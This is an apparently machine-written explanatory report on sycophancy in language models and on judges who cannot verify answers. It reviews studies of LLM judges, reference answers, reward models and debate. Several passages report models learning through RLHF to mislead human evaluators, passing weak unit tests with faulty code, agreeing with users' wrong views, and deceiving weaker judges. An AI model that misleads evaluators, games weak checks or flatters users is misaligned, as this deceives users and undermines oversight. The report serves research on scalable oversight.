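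Shared mistakes are more dangerous because they can make a bad adviser look excellent. A judge can sometimes detect them by noticing that an adviser agrees too often. Someone who is right on 70% of yes/no questions should agree with a perfect adviser on 70% of them, and with a less accurate independent adviser on fewer. The advisers who agreed with Pescetelli and Yeung's participants 80% of the time must therefore have shared their mistakes or depended on their answers. Participants without feedback rated these advisers the most competent, although agreement that high should have made them suspicious.

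This test works only for judges who know their own accuracy fairly well, and an answerer can easily pass it while copying some of the judge's answers. Suppose the judge is right 70% of the time, the answerer's own evidence is right 80% of the time, and the answerer repeats the judge's opinion on a random share of questions. The judge assumes the answers are independent and works out the answerer's accuracy from how often they agree.

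| Share of answers copied from the judge | Agreement with the judge | Accuracy the judge infers | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 66% | 90% | 79% |
| 20% | 70% | 99% | 78% |
| 50% | 81% | Over 100% | 75% |

An answerer who copies one answer in five seems almost perfect but is slightly less accurate than one who never copies. An honest answerer who was right 90% of the time would agree with the judge on only 66% of questions. A manager who promoted whoever agreed with them most often would therefore choose the copier over a much better adviser. The agreement rate is a useful measure of accuracy only if answerers don't try to raise it.

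A language model trained on raters' scores can also agree with a user who hasn't stated an opinion, if the user shares a belief that is common among raters. To the extent that training has taught the model to match its raters, its agreement is like the result of a poll of them. That result gives the user new evidence only if the raters had reasons for their belief that the user hasn't already taken into account.

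## What AI training shows when answers can and cannot be checked

Researchers can test the argument on language models by giving some judges the correct answer, withholding it from others, and keeping everything else the same. If judges who can't check rely on their own beliefs, they should make most of their mistakes on questions they would have answered wrongly themselves. Training a model on their scores should raise approval faster than accuracy. Sycophancy should also be weaker on topics where training rewarded checked answers. If careless labelling were the cause of sycophancy, we would expect some of these results too, so the most useful experiments test whether more careful judging would have helped.

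### Judging questions the judge cannot answer

In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues compared model judges with human experts. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test. Six language models answered all 200, and people marked the 1,200 answers correct or incorrect. Five of the models then acted as judges. In one task, the judge received a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and had to pick the correct one.

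The table shows Cohen's κ, which measures how much a judge agreed with the human markers beyond chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Questions it could answer, no reference | Questions it got wrong, no reference | Questions it got wrong, own answer as reference | Questions it got wrong, human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
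| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on the questions it had itself answered wrong. A correct reference restored most of the lost agreement on those same questions, so the drop was probably not mainly because they were harder to grade. Random slips don't explain it either, because each verdict was a majority vote of five attempts, which had already removed much of the random error. This is good evidence that reducing random error in labels is not enough.

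The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, since the people who marked the finance answers could see the same reference solutions. The experiment also doesn't show that judges rely more on their beliefs when a question is hard. They may rely on them equally on every question, with harm appearing only where the beliefs are wrong.

The correctness of a reference mattered most. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' overall κ was 0.69 with a human-written reference and 0.61 with a GPT-4o reference that people had verified. It was 0.46 with no reference and only 0.21 with a reference that someone had edited to contain a mistake. Such mistakes are not rare. Krumdick and colleagues examined the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the older test and found that 15 were wrong or used invalid reasoning.

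Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, give a formula for how well a judge can do without a reference. They assume that it works out its own solution and approves any answer that matches. Let c be the chance that the judge's solution is right, and ρ the chance that it matches a given wrong answer. Then

chance of scoring a correct answer above a wrong one = (1 + c − ρ) / 2,

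with ties counted as half. On a four-option question, a judge who is right 70% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly has a ρ of 0.1, so it ranks the answers correctly 80% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, the figure falls to 60%. If that judge also tends to make the same mistakes as the answerer, so that ρ is 0.5, the figure is 45%, which is worse than tossing a coin. A judge of this kind is useful only if it is right more often than it repeats the answerer's mistakes.

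The researchers found that judges did no better than chance on research mathematics, but usefully better than chance on factual questions and graduate-level science. They limit the model to questions with a single correct answer, where the judge has no outside evidence and no shortcut. A judge can sometimes catch a mistake in a calculation it couldn't have done, for instance by noticing wrong units.

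Stronger models have not removed the problem. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) reports a test on 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. Without the answer key, Claude Opus wrongly rejected about 31% of the correct answers because it could not independently work out the statistics the questions asked for. Its κ was 0.56, while a much smaller judge, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.67 with the key.

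### Judges that share the answerer's mistakes

Two models can be equally accurate and still make very different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike models are with

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If they are independent, both will be right on 64% of questions and will choose the same wrong option on about 1%, so the expected agreement is 65%. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is 0.28.

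Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to difficult questions in 14 subjects, using only their own knowledge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But Llama-3.1-70B did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, which the researchers could mark with a key, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

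All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, so Goel and colleagues also controlled for accuracy. The correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, and it was generally lower for larger judges. Similar models may also write in a similar style, which a judge could reward. The researchers measured similarity on multiple-choice answers, which don't depend on writing style, but models that choose the same options could still write alike.

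This result fits both explanations of sycophancy. The structural argument predicts that a judge will favour its own mistakes, but a developer could also treat this bias as a labelling problem and pick a judge that makes different mistakes. That may become harder, because Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes grow more alike as they become more capable.

### When the answer key contradicts the judge

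A judge who receives the correct answer may still not use it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that model judges often depart from a reference answer that conflicts with what they learned in training, even when instructed to grade against it. The paper tested this by swapping in false reference answers, so a judge that departed from the reference was sometimes right. But a judge with a false belief would presumably depart from a true reference in the same way.

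*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) found nearly the opposite. Its judges had to decide whether a model had passed the right values, such as a date or an account number, to a software tool. On two of the tests, replacing the correct value in the reference with a wrong one made judges accept correct values 15 to 57 percentage points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often.

Bayes' rule suggests why the results differ. A judge has no strong prior belief about which value belongs in a particular tool call, so the reference determines its verdict. On a question of general knowledge, the judge may already be nearly certain, and it then treats the reference as one more piece of evidence that might be wrong. Its verdict still depends on its prior, so it has not fully verified the answer. A program that compares an answer with a key has no prior, but it applies the key even when the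 key is wrong.

### Training against a judge who cannot check

The experiment by Wen and colleagues mentioned at the start of this report is the best-known test of what happens when a model trains on such scores. In one task, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. For the reading task, the researchers trained the model with two reward models, one built from people's verdicts on similar arguments and one from general user preferences.

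The reward for programming came from the two simplest unit tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that human evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests. This reward matched human verdicts more closely than a full set of tests did.

Thirty-five people then judged answers to the reading task and 10 judged answers to the programming task, without knowing whether each answer came from a model before or after training. They earned more for correct verdicts.

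| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward built for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. The evaluators hadn't become lazier, since on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's answers and wrote slightly more tests. Some of its faulty programs passed every test an evaluator wrote and were also harder to read. One passed 27% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58%, yet the evaluator caught only the untrained model's mistake.

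Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself. Accuracy then rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators mistook wrong answers for correct ones far less often than after the original training. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general. But it doesn't separate the structural explanation from the labelling one. The correct answers to the reading questions came from several people who had read the passages without a time limit, so the change could be described as either better labels or verification.

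Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged the reading experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models had never received the stories the questions were about. The code also cut the stories short before the answering model read them. Using GPT-4o to compare the cut and full versions, they found that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model they trained with the original code gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

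They then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Training with a reward model built on general preferences then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They repaired only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation. In the programming task, the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

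In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say they withheld the stories from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They also say that cutting off long inputs is common in practice.

The reply is a reasonable defence of the judge's setup, because the structural argument is about judges that can't compare an answer with the story, but it is a poor defence of cutting the story for the answerer. A model that hasn't read the relevant passage has no evidence of its own to abandon, so its persuasive arguments are closer to bluffing than to sycophancy. A better test would give the whole story to the answerer and none of it to the judge. The repaired experiment gave the whole story to both, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each change.

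The repaired experiment shows that training on preferences can make a model more accurate when the judge has the evidence. The reward model had no answer key, but it could check each argument against the text. Chandna and colleagues also accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they note that this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

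### Law, mathematics and opinion

Sycophancy varies by topic roughly as the structural argument predicts. Cheng and Reshidi cite Çelebi and colleagues (2026), who had users claim expertise and assert a wrong answer. Models adopted the wrong answer more often on questions of international law than on elementary mathematics. Cheng and Reshidi also cite Ranaldi and Pucci, who found sycophancy more pronounced on questions of opinion than on questions with an objective answer.

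But models are also much better at elementary mathematics than at international law, and a model that is less sure of its answer has more reason to listen to an expert. Suppose a model must choose between two answers and thinks a self-described expert is right 90% of the time. If it is 99% sure of a sum and the expert disagrees, it should still be 92% sure. If it is 70% sure of a point of law and the expert disagrees, it should be only 21% sure and switch to the expert's answer. An honest model would therefore change its answer more often on law, even if its training had never rewarded agreement.

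Questions of opinion are even harder to compare. When a model adopts the user's view of a film, there may be no correct answer for it to abandon. Cheng and Reshidi explain differences between topics by how a model's precision on each topic compares with its advertised precision, not by how its training was scored.

A researcher could separate these explanations by testing a model on legal and mathematical questions that it answers equally well, and with equal confidence, when nobody states an opinion. If the model still gave way to a stated opinion more often on law, competence would not explain the difference. The researcher would also need to know how training had rewarded each kind of answer. A question with a known answer can still teach a model to agree if the reward model scores responses without using that answer. Shapira and colleagues' quiz questions had known answers, for example,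 but the reward models still favoured agreement on 30 to 40% of the prompts.

### Rewards computed by a check

To train a model with verifiable rewards, developers have it write several answers to each problem. A program checks each answer, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that passed. For an ordinary mathematics problem, the program may check only the final number, while for a formal proof it checks every step.

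In the running example, checking answers reverses the incentive. With a reward of 1 for each correct answer, an answerer who has evidence for "no" and shares the judge's prior gets 0.26 more reward on average by saying "no" than by saying "yes". At β = 10, training on checked answers would reduce the share of "yes" answers in these cases from 10% to less than 1%, whereas training on the plausibility score raised it to 62%.

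The reward covers only what the program checks. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their model for choosing the right answer to a reading question, its choices improved, but its explanations, which did not affect the reward, were generally unconvincing. The same limit appeared in the programming task, where a reward based on two simple tests produced programs that passed simple tests.

An ordinary answer key also doesn't reward a model for rejecting the question. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test from the MathArena project that gives models false mathematical statements to prove. A model scores zero if it treats the statement as true and tries to prove it, and gets the full three points only if it explicitly says the statement is false. If every training problem has a solution, a model that always accepts the question gets the same reward as one that would detect a false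 statement.

The same reasoning applies to users' opinions. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of equations, and no user insists on a wrong answer to any of them. A model that tends to give way to users will earn the same reward as one that tends to resist them, so training does not directly favour either. The developer can change this by adding users' wrong opinions to some of the problems, as the developers of synthetic training data do.

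Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy trained a model on true/false questions that came with users' opinions. One of the rewards they tried, alongside the Bayesian Truth Serum, was based on an answer key, and its result is direct evidence that such a reward can teach a model to resist a user's opinion. But they tested the model on new questions of the same kind, so the result doesn't show whether it would also resist a user's view of a business plan or a historical dispute.

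Gains from training on checkable answers may carry over to other subjects, since a model that learns to work through a problem before answering may do so there too. But when Anthropic's automated researchers did a run limited to novel methods, the improvement on the tests barely carried over to open-ended conversation, although the winning method may not have used a verifiable reward.

Researchers can measure carry-over without an answer key by checking whether a model's answer to an open question changes with the user's view. This test would not detect a mistaken belief that the model learned from its raters and repeats to every user.

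### Debate, critique and smaller checks

A judge who can't check a whole answer may still be able to check one part of it. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, one of them is wrong, and the judge has time to examine only one step. A judge who picks a step at random will find the mistake 5% of the time. If a second model identifies the wrong step, the judge can find the mistake every time. The judge doesn't have to trust the second model, because examining the step will show whether it is wrong.

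In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. This helps the judge verify an answer only if the argument eventually reaches something the judge can check. Otherwise, the two sides' arguments may cancel out and leave the judge with their original belief, so both debaters have reason to appeal to that belief.

Results with human judges have varied. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that two-turn debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that longer debates between models did help judges who couldn't read the story they were asked about. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% without a debate. The software marked which of the debaters' quotations came from the story, so the judges could rely on those quotations even if they trusted neither debater. Without such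 aids, a judge has only the arguments to go on, as Wen and colleagues' reward models did.

McAleese and colleagues reported in 2024 that model-written critiques also helped people catch bugs in model-written code. But Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of critique, debate and similar aids have not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. An aid that helps people catch ordinary mistakes may help much less once training has removed the mistakes people notice.

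Splitting a task into parts has a similar appeal, but small errors add up. If an answer has ten parts and a judge assesses each one correctly 95% of the time, independently, the judge will get all ten right about 60% of the time. At 99% per part, that rises to about 90%. The parts must also cover everything that matters, because someone can mislead a user with examples that are all true, as the experiment with number sequences showed.

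A checklist can help a judge more than a reference answer when many different replies would be acceptable. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) studied fourteen fast judge models that give a verdict without reasoning first. On questions with one correct answer, eleven of them reached 90% to 93% accuracy when given a reference answer, about level with Claude Opus. But on a test of whether replies followed precise instructions, one of these judges was right 28% of the time with a reference answer and 50% with a checklist. A reference answer shows only one way of meeting the requirements, so a judge can do better by checking each requirement separately.

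*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found the same contrast between tasks. On questions with one correct answer, judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.92 with a reference and 0.65 with neither a reference nor background information. When they had to find errors in summaries, where many versions could be correct, a reference summary did not help (0.55 with it, 0.57 without). The judges marked correct sentences as wrong because they differed from the reference. Developers therefore can't make every task checkable just by hiring an expert to write a good answer.

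### Judges weaker than the models they assess

Using a weaker judge to assess a stronger model is especially risky without a reference answer. Qiu and colleagues' model judges did worse than random guessing against a deceptive model 5 to 20 times their size. But a weak judge can do well with a correct reference. In Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, Qwen 2.5 7B could give better verdicts with a human-written reference than GPT-4o gave without one.

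A developer can try to correct a weak judge statistically, for example by verifying a small number of answers, measuring how often the judge gets them wrong, and adjusting its other scores. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, no method of correction can reduce the number of verified answers needed by more than half. An evaluation that would take 1,000 verified answers without a judge will still take at least 500 with one, however many unverified scores the judge adds.

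This result comes closer than most to separating the two explanations of sycophancy, because it allows for the best possible correction of the judge's biases. More labels from the same judge don't replace missing verified labels. However, the theorem is about measuring a model's accuracy rather than training the model, and it doesn't rule out better results from a judge that is more accurate than the model.

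Some answers, such as research proposals, are hard to check before anyone acts on them. In *TASTE*, published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. There were 92 pairs, so that score is only about two standard errors above guessing. Even a perfect score would mean only that a model could predict which proposal experts prefer. Someone would have to carry out the research to find out whether the experts had chosen the better one.
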